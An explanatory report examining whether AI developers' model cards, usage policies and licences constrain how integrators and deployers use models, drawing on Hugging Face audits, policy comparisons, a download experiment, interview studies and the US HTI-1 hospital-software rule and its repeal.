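# Do published intended-use and limitation statements constrain how AI models are deployed?

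## What are these statements, and what would it mean for one to constrain a deployment?

AI developers, the organisations that train models, usually publish documents alongside them. Some contain an intended-use statement, in which the developer describes what the model is for and which uses are out of scope. Some contain a limitation statement, in which the developer describes where the model fails or where people should not rely on it. Others set out what users may not do. People usually use the model through a product that another company has built, so the documents' effect depends mostly on what that company does with them.

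Governments have come to expect such statements. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, notes that leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the US government to report the appropriate and inappropriate uses of their models. The commitments did not oblige them to enforce anything.

### The documents

Five types of document are easy to confuse. They differ most in whether anyone has to obey them.

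| Document | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The developer | Programmers and organisations choosing a model | No |
| System card | The developer | Mainly researchers, regulators and business customers | No |
| Acceptable use policy | The developer; hosts often have their own | Everyone who uses the model | Yes, if terms of service or a licence include it |
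| Use-restricted licence | The developer | Anyone who downloads or passes on the model | On paper; its force in court is uncertain |
| Instructions for use | The provider of a finished, regulated product | The organisation that puts the product to use | Where a law requires users to follow them |

A model card is a short document covering a model's intended uses, out-of-scope uses, test results and limitations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), for example, is eight pages long. The company recommends the model for work such as advanced coding and tasks with very long inputs, and lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and occasional slowness as known limitations. These entries are advice, and the company refers readers to a separate policy on prohibited uses for rules.

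A system card is a longer report, mostly on safety testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two versions of its Claude model has more than 200 pages, on subjects from biological weapons to the model's own welfare. Its table of contents has no heading for intended uses, and its introduction covers prohibited and high-risk uses in one sentence that refers to the company's usage policy. The term can also mean a description of a whole product. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta formalised this idea on the ground that risk arises where data, model and product meet.

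An acceptable use policy is a list of prohibited uses that the developer makes binding through its terms of service or a licence. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers programmers, customers who use the models through a cloud service, and the end users of products that other companies have built. The policy prohibits some uses outright, such as weapons design, and sets conditions on others that Anthropic considers high-risk, such as decisions about credit or medical treatment. These policies change often. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks them, dates Anthropic's current version to 12 November 2026. A revision of OpenAI's rules took effect eight days later, according to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026).

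Model cards and use policies differ in legal force. Klyman explains that a model card is not an enforceable contract, and that licences and terms of service do not generally refer to it, so a developer that calls a use out of scope in the card has not prohibited it. One of his examples is GPT-NeoX-20B, a language model from the research group EleutherAI. The group wrote in the model card that the model was not a product and was unsuitable for human-facing interactions without supervision, but released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that allows any use.

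GPT-NeoX-20B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run them without the developer's involvement. Users need no account with the developer, so any rules have to be in the licence. A use-restricted licence, such as Meta's for its Llama models, lets anyone download a model but forbids named uses. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, argue that a developer cannot easily get the same result by adding a policy to an ordinary open-source licence, because the licence has already granted broad and unconditional rights. Alibaba has done roughly this with its Qwen models, releasing most of them under Apache 2.0 and publishing a separate usage policy that neither the model cards nor the licences mention. Even a use-restricted licence may be weak, because it relies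 on copyright, and the courts have not settled whether copyright covers a model's parameters.

Instructions for use come from product regulation, and makers of medical devices have long had to supply them. These instructions describe a finished product for a specified purpose, whereas a model card usually describes a general component. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, extends the idea to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act calls the use that a provider specifies the "intended purpose", which carries legal duties, unlike the similar entry in a model card.

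### What the 2019 proposal expected of readers

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), most of whom worked at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at a conference in January 2019. A model card is a record of one or two pages released with a model. They objected that organisations had no way to learn about a model's systematic errors before using it. Commercial face-analysis systems, for instance, were already on the market when researchers showed that they made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. One stated aim of the cards was to minimise the use of models in contexts that did not suit them.

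The intended-use section was meant to let readers quickly grasp what a model should and should not be used for, and why its developers had built it. Mitchell and colleagues took inspiration for the out-of-scope entry from warning labels on food and toys. They suggested wording such as "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word), and advised developers to recommend a more suitable model where one existed.

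They also wrote two sample cards. One described a model that detects smiles in photographs, for uses such as finding smiling pictures in a collection. The card warned against using it to detect emotion, because the people who labelled the images had judged physical appearance, not feelings. The other described a classifier that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Its intended uses included helping human moderators, but fully automated moderation and judgements about specific individuals were out of scope.

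These warnings are meant to inform decisions. Mitchell and colleagues expected software developers to take the card into account when designing a product, and organisations to consult it when deciding whether to adopt a model. People affected by a model could use its card to pursue remedies. The proposal relies on informing readers and includes no way to hold them to the statement. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they wanted outside audits as a complement. They left the question of how different readers would interpret and use the information to future research.

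Google still describes the intended-usage section as guidance for programmers, but the emphasis has shifted. *Explore a model card*, Google's guide for readers, explains the section's value partly in terms of a model's benefits over other models, which is closer to a product description than a warning label.

### From developer to end user

The reader whom Mitchell and colleagues had in mind may be several companies away from the developer. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) illustrates the distance with a customer-service chatbot, and the example is easy to fill in. Suppose that an insurer wants a chatbot on its website:

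- The **developer** trains the underlying language model.
- A **host** offers the model to others. It may be a cloud service or a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face.
- An **integrator**, in this case a software company, builds the chatbot on the model. It connects the insurer's documents and adds filters.
- The **deployer** is the insurer, which puts the finished product to use.
- The **end user** is the customer who asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe.

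One company can fill several of these roles, and the chain can be longer. The integrator may start from a derivative model, which somebody made by further training, merging or converting another model. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that the people who modify models range from individuals to large corporations, and that the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change they make.

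According to *Position is Power* (2025), developers do not necessarily know all the applications of their models, and deployers lack awareness of the models' limitations. In the insurer's case, the developer knows how often the model invents facts but has never heard of the insurer. The insurer knows what a wrong answer about cover would cost a customer, but it bought a chatbot and may not know which model runs inside it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) adds that poor communication between organisations lets an upstream fault, such as a flawed model update, spread to many downstream products. A limitation statement is one of the few ways a developer could warn the organisations downstream.

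### What counts as constraint

A statement constrains a deployment if it causes an integrator or deployer to drop the plan, narrow it or add safeguards. Testing this means comparing what the company did with what it would have done if the developer had published nothing.

Suppose the insurer's chatbot runs on one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendation on an insurance claim before anyone acts on it, unless the decision is to pay. If the insurer had planned to let the chatbot settle claims, it might drop the plan, limit the chatbot to general questions about cover, or have staff check every proposed refusal. Any of these would count as constraint. But if the insurer's own rules already required a human decision on every claim, it would comply without changing anything, so compliance alone is weak evidence of constraint.

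The insurer could also switch to a model whose developer sets no such condition. The first developer would then lose a customer, and the chatbot would settle claims anyway. Klyman thinks this possibility may discourage some developers from adopting a policy at all, since cautious legal departments could steer clients towards less restricted models. A constraint can also do harm, as when a vague warning puts a hospital off a use that would have helped its patients.

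Whether a statement has any such effect depends on five conditions.

1. **The statement exists.** At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose appropriate and inappropriate uses of its models. Fortune (2025) reported the following April that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page now includes one.
2. **It travels with the model.** Copies on other sites, derivative models and finished products have to carry the statement or at least lead back to it.
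3. **Someone reads it.** The reader also needs some say in the decision. A programmer at the software company may study the model card closely and have no influence over how the insurer handles claims.
4. **The reader acts on it.** Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, writes its own model cards and uses them to decide which models its staff and students may access. Even so, its report, *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025), concedes that "information exposure alone does not guarantee better decisions".
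5. **A violation has consequences.** The developer, a host, a regulator or a court has to find out and respond.

A model card depends on the first four conditions, so modest failure rates at each step can combine into a large one. In a hypothetical example where each condition held in eight cases out of ten, independently of the others, the card would influence about four deployments in ten (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

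A binding rule can also constrain people who have never read it. Anthropic monitors use of its models and may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a customer whom it suspects of a violation. Its products also block some outputs as the model produces them. The two versions of Claude in the 2026 system card are the same model, but the public version has filters for dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity, which the company relaxes for vetted organisations. Someone who asks the public version for help with a biological weapon triggers the filter whether or not they know the policy. Anthropic acknowledges that some harmless requests trigger it too.

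Blocking covers less than the policies do. A filter can recognise a request for a weapon recipe, but it can hardly tell from a conversation's text whether a claims handler later checked a chatbot's refusal of a claim. For such conditions, the developer still depends on people reading and obeying the rule. A developer could also install the same filter without publishing a policy, so the filter's effect is not necessarily due to the policy. The policy is partly responsible where it determines what the filter looks for or gives the developer the contractual right to suspend an account.

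Fear of penalties may also encourage compliance. Klyman expects companies to follow acceptable use policies, even those of open-weight models, because they want to avoid legal risk, but he doubts that the policies change much for the average individual. His argument is plausible, but he does not support it with measurements of compliance.

### Why evidence is hard to get

When a company drops a deployment because of a limitation statement, the decision leaves almost no trace. An insurer that shelves its chatbot after reading such a statement has no reason to announce it, and the developer may never find out. If a company ignores a warning and its deployment injures someone, the case can end up in a newspaper or a court. Known cases therefore overrepresent failures and will understate how often the statements work.

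Most developers see only part of what happens downstream, so their own records cannot give a full account of how their models are used. Developers of open-weight models see very little, because people often run the models on their own machines or through another company's service. Chae and colleagues note that developers often lack practical means to monitor or detect such use. Developers that serve their models directly can observe far more, but Klyman found that they rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Some also negotiate separate, private terms with business customers, so what looks to an outsider like a violation may be a use that the developer has approved.

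Researchers have only partial methods. Interviews can uncover some abandoned plans, although people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they were. Enforcement reports count the violations a developer caught but don't show how many it missed. An experiment that gives a model card to some programmers and withholds it from others comes closest to showing what would have happened without the card, but its participants choose without the budget, deadline and sales targets that affect an insurer's decision to launch.

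## What do the statements say, and how often are they missing?

Most evidence on how often developers publish intended-use and limitation statements comes from Hugging Face, because researchers can download its model cards in bulk and search them. There are few enough use policies that researchers can read them line by line.

### What model cards contain

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models that Hugging Face hosted on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (42.8%) had a model card, although the paper also gives the share as 44.2%. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most of the models without cards were ones that few people used.

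The researchers sorted the text of each card into standard sections by keyword, then used software to group sentences on the same topic. Developers had described the training in 74.3% of cards but the limitations in only 17.4%. Cards for the most popular models were fuller:

| | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Cards with a limitations section | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Cards with an evaluation section | 15.4% | 47.0% |
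| Limitations sections with a disclaimer | 11.6% | 89.2% |
| Limitations sections on weaknesses of the training data | 30.1% | 51.4% |
| Limitations sections on weaknesses of the model | 27.2% | 54.0% |
| Uses sections that name a misuse or out-of-scope use | 8.1% | 44.6% |

The last row leaves out cards with no uses section, so the share of all cards that named a misuse was presumably lower than 8.1%.

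Among the popular models, disclaimers were much more common than descriptions of a particular weakness. In one typical disclaimer, the developer told third parties who deployed the model that they were responsible for reducing the risks, which gives an integrator little to act on. A more useful entry, from another card, was that a summarising model may ignore anything after the first 1,024 tokens. A programmer who reads that knows to split long documents.

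The share of cards with a limitations section was also falling, by about 0.28 percentage points per week after adjusting for model type. The number of models on the site was doubling every 22 weeks, so brief cards from newcomers may account for much of the decline. Effort probably matters too, since Hugging Face's own user study had found that limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

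### Newer counts

The 2022 figures are out of date, and they may have overstated how much was documented even then. Some software tools automatically create a model card with the standard headings and placeholder text such as "More information needed", which a keyword search can count as content. Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open-source software), removed such placeholders before counting. In June 2024 data on 456,545 ready-to-use models, they found that developers had documented some evaluation for 15.9% and risks or limitations for 2.2%.

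The 2.2% is a share of all models, including those without a card, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier 17.4%. But Chakraborti and colleagues report that the rate among models with cards was still much lower than in the earlier study. Some of that gap may reflect changes on Hugging Face between 2022 and 2024. Few of these models matter much in practice, since only 5.46% supported any application on the site.

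The study is more informative about which developers disclose risks. Among 7,092 models with published training data, the odds of having risk documentation were about 2.5 times as high when the developer had also reported an evaluation. Models for medicine or finance were not significantly more likely to have it than other models, although mistakes in those fields can have serious consequences. In a subset of 789 models that competed on a public leaderboard, each additional standard deviation of accuracy was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having risk documentation. Only about 69 models in that subset had any, so the estimate is rough, but it fits the researchers' concern that competing on accuracy draws attention away from safety.

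Audits of smaller or more popular groups give higher figures. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) covered 100 Hugging Face cards of varied types and found that roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. Developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. *Learning From the Best* (2026) used a keyword check on 18 cards of popular models and found that 12 had a section on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. A section on any one of these topics counted, so the result does not show that limitations sections have become more common since 2022.

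A much larger measurement suggests instead that most models lack limitation statements. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) used an automated tool to check about 98,000 Hugging Face models, and found technical limitations for 16.74% and a safety risk assessment for 9.76%. The tool also found no intended-use entry for any model, which cannot be right because many model cards have one, so it may have missed limitations too.

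Together, the audits suggest that a company will probably find some statement of a model's uses or limits if it chooses a well-known model, but probably not if it chooses an obscure derivative. The quality of these statements is harder to measure, and none of the counts show whether a stated limitation is accurate or whether the developer left out the most important one.

### Warnings that the licence does not back

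Popular models now nearly always have a model card, but few have binding rules on use. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. For most of the others, anything the developer wrote about unsuitable uses was non-binding advice.

Klyman collected examples of such advice in 2024. Besides GPT-NeoX-20B, whose developer warned against unsupervised contact with people, he lists two models from large companies:

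- **MPT-30B**, from the data company Databricks. The model card advised against deploying it without further training, and against human-facing uses without guardrails and user consent. The licence was Apache 2.0.
- **Phi-2**, from Microsoft. The card put direct adoption for production tasks out of scope unless the user evaluated the model first. The licence was the MIT licence, which is as permissive as Apache 2.0 about what people do with the model.

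A company that put MPT-30B straight into a customer chatbot would have gone against Databricks' advice without breaking any use restriction in the licence. Databricks could have set binding rules, as it did in the acceptable use policy for another of its models, DBRX.

Sometimes the licence restricts use in a different way from the model card. Meta advised against using MusicGen-Large, its music-generation model, in other applications without further work on the risks, but the licence bars commercial use. A hobbyist could therefore build a free application without assessing any risks, but a business could not sell one even after assessing them all.

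Developers may have good reasons to leave out use restrictions. Klyman points out that a policy against harmful outputs can deter outside researchers who test a model's safety by trying to make it produce such outputs. That argument is more persuasive for a research model than for one that companies are likely to build into products.

### How far use policies agree

Klyman also carried out the most detailed comparison of the binding rules. He went line by line through the acceptable use policies that 30 developers had in April 2024 and found 127 kinds of prohibited use. Anthropic prohibited 69 of them, OpenAI and Cohere 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates only six.

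The most common prohibitions were on misinformation and harassment, each in 26 policies. Only eight policies restricted medical advice, seven covered weapons, and seven covered surveillance. Nine start-ups prohibited political uses such as campaigning, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Some rules were very specific. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, did not let customers automatically post its model's text anywhere that more than 100 people might see it.

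Klyman counted two policies as matching on one of the 127 kinds of use if both prohibited it or neither mentioned it. Anthropic's policy matched those of AI21 Labs, Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Mistral and Stability AI on less than 60% of them. Amazon's cloud service offered models from all seven companies, so a customer could face quite different rules depending on whose model it picked.

Two short policies will have a high match rate whatever they prohibit, because uses that neither prohibits count as matches. The Technology Innovation Institute prohibited six uses and the American company Together seven, so their policies would have matched on 114 of the 127 kinds, or 90%, even if the two lists had nothing in common. Klyman's coding also makes some disagreements look larger than they are. He counted two prohibitions as the same only if the wording was nearly identical, and all 30 developers had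 a general ban on illegal content. For example, nine policies did not explicitly mention harm to children, but the general ban would cover child sexual abuse material wherever it is illegal.

The disagreement is more serious for uses that are legal but risky. A company planning a symptom checker in 2024 would have found medical advice restricted in eight of the 30 policies. If that was a problem, it could have used a model covered by one of the other 22.

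A longer list of prohibited uses does not necessarily make a policy stricter. Developers of open-weight models prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. According to Klyman, this may be because open developers often cannot enforce their policies against individual users, so they give up little by adding a prohibition.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of integrators now

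Both companies revised their policies in November 2026. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit customers from automating high-stakes actions without human review in sensitive areas, including medicine, insurance, credit, employment and housing. OpenAI defines these actions as steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety, access to essential services or similar interests. A separate clause covers tools that give people tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence.

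OpenAI used to have more direct influence over what integrators built. Until October 2022, integrators needed its approval for their applications, and until that November they had to register them, according to the policy's changelog. OpenAI then switched to monitoring for violations. It dropped an explicit ban on military uses in 2024, and now requires prior approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. Platforms that give others direct access to its models also need approval, but a company that only builds a model into its own product does not.

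Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications. Rijo (2026) compared the old and new texts in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, an article for a marketing trade site, and found some substantive changes. Anthropic replaced seven broad high-risk categories with 11 named areas and added six kinds of physical action, such as steering a vehicle or giving a patient a drug. It removed automated news content from the high-risk list. It also dropped a ban on targeting voters with personalised messages, though it still prohibits deceptive campaigning.

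In the high-risk areas, Anthropic requires two things. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation, with the authority to change it, before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it as a decision. The person affected must also learn that AI was involved. The company spells out what counts as high-risk in each area:

- **Health.** The requirements apply to diagnosis, to changes in treatment or dose, and to interpreting a person's symptoms or test results. They do not apply to general explanations of how a treatment works.
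- **Finance.** They apply to a personal recommendation to buy or sell a particular investment, and to advice on someone's own taxes. Explaining how investing works is exempt.
- **Credit.** They apply to approving or refusing a loan, setting its terms, and producing a credit score for such a decision. Unlike the payment of an insurance claim, the approval of a loan still needs human review.

A clinic's chatbot may therefore explain what a blood-pressure drug does, but a qualified person must check the advice before the chatbot tells a particular patient to halve the dose.

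The 2026 revision also applies the conditions to more products. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) limited the high-risk requirements to outputs that reached consumers and exempted dealings between businesses. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for a high-risk recommendation. A scoring tool that only a lender's staff see may have been exempt before, but the revised requirements cover it.

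The two companies still disagree on some major uses. Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions in law enforcement, such as whom to arrest, while OpenAI may approve law enforcement uses that preserve human judgement. OpenAI prohibits political campaigning, which Anthropic allows within limits. Both policies also let the company agree to different terms with some customers.

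### Which clauses an outsider could check

OpenAI's policy prohibits building or offering tools that give licensed advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This clause is hard to apply because the policy does not define appropriate involvement. If a company builds a chatbot that tells people with diabetes how to adjust their insulin, a doctor could approve every answer, check a sample each month, or advise on the design once before launch. The company could argue that any of these was appropriate, and OpenAI could disagree. The October 2025 version, as quoted by the blog Practice Source, at least gave legal and medical advice as examples, but the current clause omits them.

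One advantage of this vagueness is that a single standard can cover both an insulin chatbot and a tool that drafts tenancy agreements, which probably need different levels of supervision. But it may also lead a cautious integrator to do more than OpenAI wanted, and it lets a careless one do very little and still claim to comply.

Anthropic's review requirement is more precise. The policy specifies when the review must happen and what authority the reviewer needs, and it defines a qualified person as someone with relevant training or experience, plus a licence where the law requires one. An auditor with access to a company's records could check all of that, but someone outside the company without those records could not. The review must also be meaningful, which is harder to check even with the records, because they would not easily show whether a clinician considered a recommendation or just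 clicked "approve".

Anthropic's rule on chatbots is much easier to test. Companies must disclose that a public-facing chatbot is an AI, either at the start of each chat session or in the product's interface, so a customer, journalist or regulator can check by opening the chatbot. But the notice does not have to name Claude or Anthropic, so someone who finds a chatbot without a notice may have no way of knowing which developer's policy applies or where to report it.

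## Do integrators and deployers read the statements, and does reading change what they do?

Even a precise clause cannot affect a product's design if nobody involved has read it. Direct evidence about readers is scarce and comes mainly from one field experiment on Hugging Face, two small sets of interviews and surveys, and a US rule that put intended-use statements into hospital software for almost two years.

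### What happened when 42 models gained a card

In November 2022 Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 models on Hugging Face. The models were among the site's 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote the cards, which took about 40 minutes each and were roughly 600 words long. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and 16 in the week of 14 November, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after.

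Downloads rise and fall for many reasons unrelated to cards, so a plain before-and-after comparison would have been unreliable. The researchers therefore randomly sampled 92 other models that met the same conditions and left them unchanged as controls. They analysed the results with a method economists call difference-in-differences. If, for example, downloads rose by 30% for the models with new cards and by 10% for the controls, downloads for the first group would presumably have risen by 10% anyway, so the estimated effect of the cards would be the other 20 percentage points.

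The researchers' equation expresses the same idea:

Y = β₀ + β₁T + β₂P + β₃(T × P)

Y is a model's weekly downloads divided by its own average before the upload, which stops a few popular models from dominating the result. T is 1 for a model that received a card and 0 for a control, and P is 1 after the upload and 0 before. β₂ is the change among the controls, and β₃ is the additional change among models with new cards. β₃ measures the effect of the cards only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without them. Nobody can observe directly whether they would have, but choosing controls of similar age and popularity makes it more plausible.

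The two batches gave very different results. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each estimate is.

| | Uploaded week of 7 November | Uploaded week of 14 November |
|---|---|---|
| Models that received a card | 26 | 16 |
| Change in their downloads | +2.2% (−1.5 to 5.9) | +29.0% (10.6 to 47.5) |
| Change among the controls | +2.4% (0.5 to 4.4) | No significant change |

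In the later batch, downloads rose significantly more for the models with new cards than for the controls (p = 0.01). In the earlier batch, downloads changed almost identically in the two groups. Averaged over all 42 models, downloads rose by about 12%, and nearly all of that came from the 16 models in the later batch. With so few models, a handful that happened to become popular that month could account for much of the rise.

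Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, because fewer people were looking for models. This explanation is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and should have dampened interest in the later batch too. The researchers also acknowledge that their sample was small and recommend larger randomised studies.

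Even a reliable 29% increase would show only that cards make models more popular. Download counts do not show what people built, whether they read the limitations, or whether they stayed within the intended use. Suppose a new card warns that a model performs badly on medical text. A hospital reads the warning and chooses another model, while three online shops find the card helpful and download the model for product reviews. Downloads rise, and the warning has steered the hospital away from an unsuitable model. But downloads would rise just as much if three hospitals had downloaded the model because they liked the card's clear instructions and ignored the warning.

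The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the limitations section from that of the rest of the card. A 600-word card can explain what a model does and how to run it, and either explanation could attract users by itself. Liang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the layout of an open-source project's home page influenced its popularity. If model cards work the same way, developers have a commercial reason to publish them, but one that has little to do with discouraging unsuitable uses.

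### What readers look for in a card

*User Studies*, part of a 2022 Hugging Face guidebook, describes the company's survey of eight people, including two machine-learning engineers, a lawyer, a policy manager and an executive assistant. When asked what they needed to know about a model, three mentioned its task or subject area, two its training, and two the code for using it. Bias, limitations and the licence also came up.

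Respondents also ranked the sections of a card by which they would look at first, and the section on bias, risks and limitations came second. However, the overall ranking was close to the order in which the questionnaire listed the sections, so some respondents may have just followed the list. Their answers are also a weak guide to what they read when facing a deadline.

The free-text answers are more informative. According to Hugging Face's *Appendix* to the survey, model users care a lot about whether the licence legally allows them to use a model for a given task. One respondent complained that customers need licence information and generally don't have it. A restriction may get more attention from customers like these if it is in the licence than if it is in a model card, where it is only advice. Another respondent thought that a card gives people all the information they need about a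 model, and warned developers, "If you don't write one, nobody will use your model."

In a larger interview study, *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues looked at whether readers could understand a model card and act on it. They first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Each spent an hour thinking aloud while reading the card of a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and two alternative formats. The experts considered their own needs and those of an analyst who uses such models at work without formal training in them.

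All ten doubted that such an analyst would understand the card or know what to do with it, and all found it too long to skim. Six thought its language and layout suited engineers, and one of them compared it to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A policy researcher called the card "fantastic" for an engineer building with the model but was unsure whether it contained what the engineer's client needed. That client is the deployer, who often makes the decisions an intended-use statement is meant to influence.

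Some experts criticized the card's content. It described the model's training data as "fairly neutral", and one expert asked what that meant. Another said that ethics statements in general are often a "cop-out" because they mention some bias without giving readers anything they can use. A third wanted to know what her responsibility was when using a model and what power she had to do anything about its problems, questions a card can leave unanswered even if it lists many limitations.

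One expert, a doctoral student who worked on auditing, said that some people read documentation from start to finish but others open it only when they run into a problem. She wondered how many would read it all in advance "when they're actually on the job". Reading only when stuck is harmless for installation instructions but more serious for an intended-use statement, because by the time a programmer runs into trouble, the company has usually chosen the model and may have promised the product to a customer.

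Crisan and colleagues then built an interactive card and showed it to 20 analysts without formal training in machine learning, half of whom rarely or never wrote code. The card opened with a short summary, and analysts could click to see technical details. They could type in their own sentences and dispute the model's answers. They could also see how accurate the model was for different groups of people, with a warning where a group had too little test data for a reliable result.

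Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the new version easier to read and understand than the standard card, and 15 said they would use it in their daily work. One analyst, who had looked at the standard card only minutes earlier, said the new version let her understand "what this model actually is supposed to be used for". But four analysts felt overloaded by the text, charts and options.

These figures probably make the interactive card look better than it is. Everyone saw the standard card first and then received a demonstration of the interactive one, so they had more practice and help by the time they judged it. The researchers also paid participants to look at both cards, and no participant was choosing a model for a real product.

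The interviews include one small case in which reading changed a judgement. An expert saw a high score for a particular group and concluded that the model worked well for it, then noticed that the score was based on few examples and revised that view. Crisan and colleagues want cards to encourage this kind of "productive skepticism". They argue that readers who can try out a model's weaknesses will grasp its unsuitable uses more intuitively than readers who are only told about them. The argument is plausible, but the interviews don't show that such a change of opinion would lead a company to narrow a deployment.

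### Thirty-one facts in American hospital software

In the United States, a federal rule brought similar statements much closer to the people who rely on a model. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies patient-record software for hospitals and doctors. Certification is voluntary, but some federal and state programmes encourage or require certified software, the trade news site Healthcare Dive reports. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians used certified software, according to the law firm Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

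The rule, known as HTI-1, came out in January 2024 and applied in practice from January 2025. It covered predictive tools that a vendor supplied with certified software, such as an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each tool, the vendor had to make 31 facts available to users. ONC called them source attributes, but many people called them model cards. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on the rule's repeal, describes what they covered:

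- who developed the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it was meant for
- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performed
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

The list also included out-of-scope uses, according to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, an association for health technology professionals. A sepsis alert's entry could therefore state that the alert should be used for adult inpatients and not for children. The rule also required vendors to manage the risks of the predictive tools they supplied.

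The rule solved two problems with ordinary model cards by making the statement compulsory and attaching it to the finished product instead of leaving it on a developer's website. But it did not require vendors to display the statement directly. HIMSS explains that they could also put it behind a further click or provide a link. A doctor could therefore use a sepsis alert every day without ever seeing its intended use.

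ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet from the month before the requirement took effect, urged clinicians to ask their managers and software vendors to "show me the source attributes!" ONC's economic case, however, depended on hospitals as buyers. The agency expected better information to lead them to choose and use more accurate models. It estimated savings of up to $3 billion over ten years for sepsis alone, an unusually explicit prediction that reading a statement would change what a deployer does.

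### Whether anyone opened them

Less than a year after source attributes first appeared in hospital software, the agency, then called ASTP/ONC, proposed to abolish the requirement. In *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025), published on 29 December 2025, it wrote that it had "no publicly available evidence" that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified even one source attribute.

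The agency also knew of no public evidence that the requirement had benefited patients, for example by leading hospitals to remove a deficient algorithm or to test one on their own data. It had found no published research in which the information improved how hospitals evaluated AI. The agency had originally assumed that the information would help organisations decide whether to use a tool, and it concluded that this assumption "was incorrect".

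The proposal contains no counts of how often anyone opened the facts. The agency based its claim that clinicians don't read them on an April 2025 letter suggesting deregulation from the EHR Association, a trade group for makers of electronic health records. In it, the vendors reported that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with the information during care. The vendors had to build and maintain the displays, so they had an obvious interest in the claim. They may also have been able to count how often users opened the facts, since the information was inside their own products.

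The lack of public evidence is also weak grounds for concluding that nobody read the facts, since hospitals rarely publish their reasons for choosing or rejecting software. Researchers also had little time to study purchasing decisions, because they had to wait for hospitals to make some before they could collect data and publish. Many hospitals had presumably chosen their predictive tools before 2025, and the list did not exist then.

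Still, the vendors may well have been right about clinicians. Experts similarly told Crisan and colleagues that they doubted busy people without technical training would get much out of a model card. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert has to decide within minutes what to do for the patient. She can't switch the hospital to another model, and she can't tell from a description of the training data whether this particular alert is correct.

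The agency had other reasons for the repeal besides readership. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI and on racial equity that the original rule cited, and had ordered agencies to review measures that might hold back American AI. Vendors also complained that the rule applied to certified software but not to the many other technology companies that sell AI to hospitals. The agency agreed that its limited powers prevented it from treating similar products alike. As a result, a hospital comparing a certified vendor's sepsis alert with one from a company the rule didn't cover might have found the list for only one.

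ONC finalised the repeal, known as HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that it removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revises seven. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that the revisions drop the source attributes and vendors' duty to keep them up to date. The rule also drops the risk-management requirements, including checks on whether a vendor monitors models for declining accuracy. The changes to the source attributes take effect on 28 December.

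The $1.55 billion in that title is the health department's estimate of savings from the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the final rule, presents the cuts as a way to reduce the burden on developers and encourage innovation. The EHR Association (2026) welcomed the adoption of several of its recommendations.

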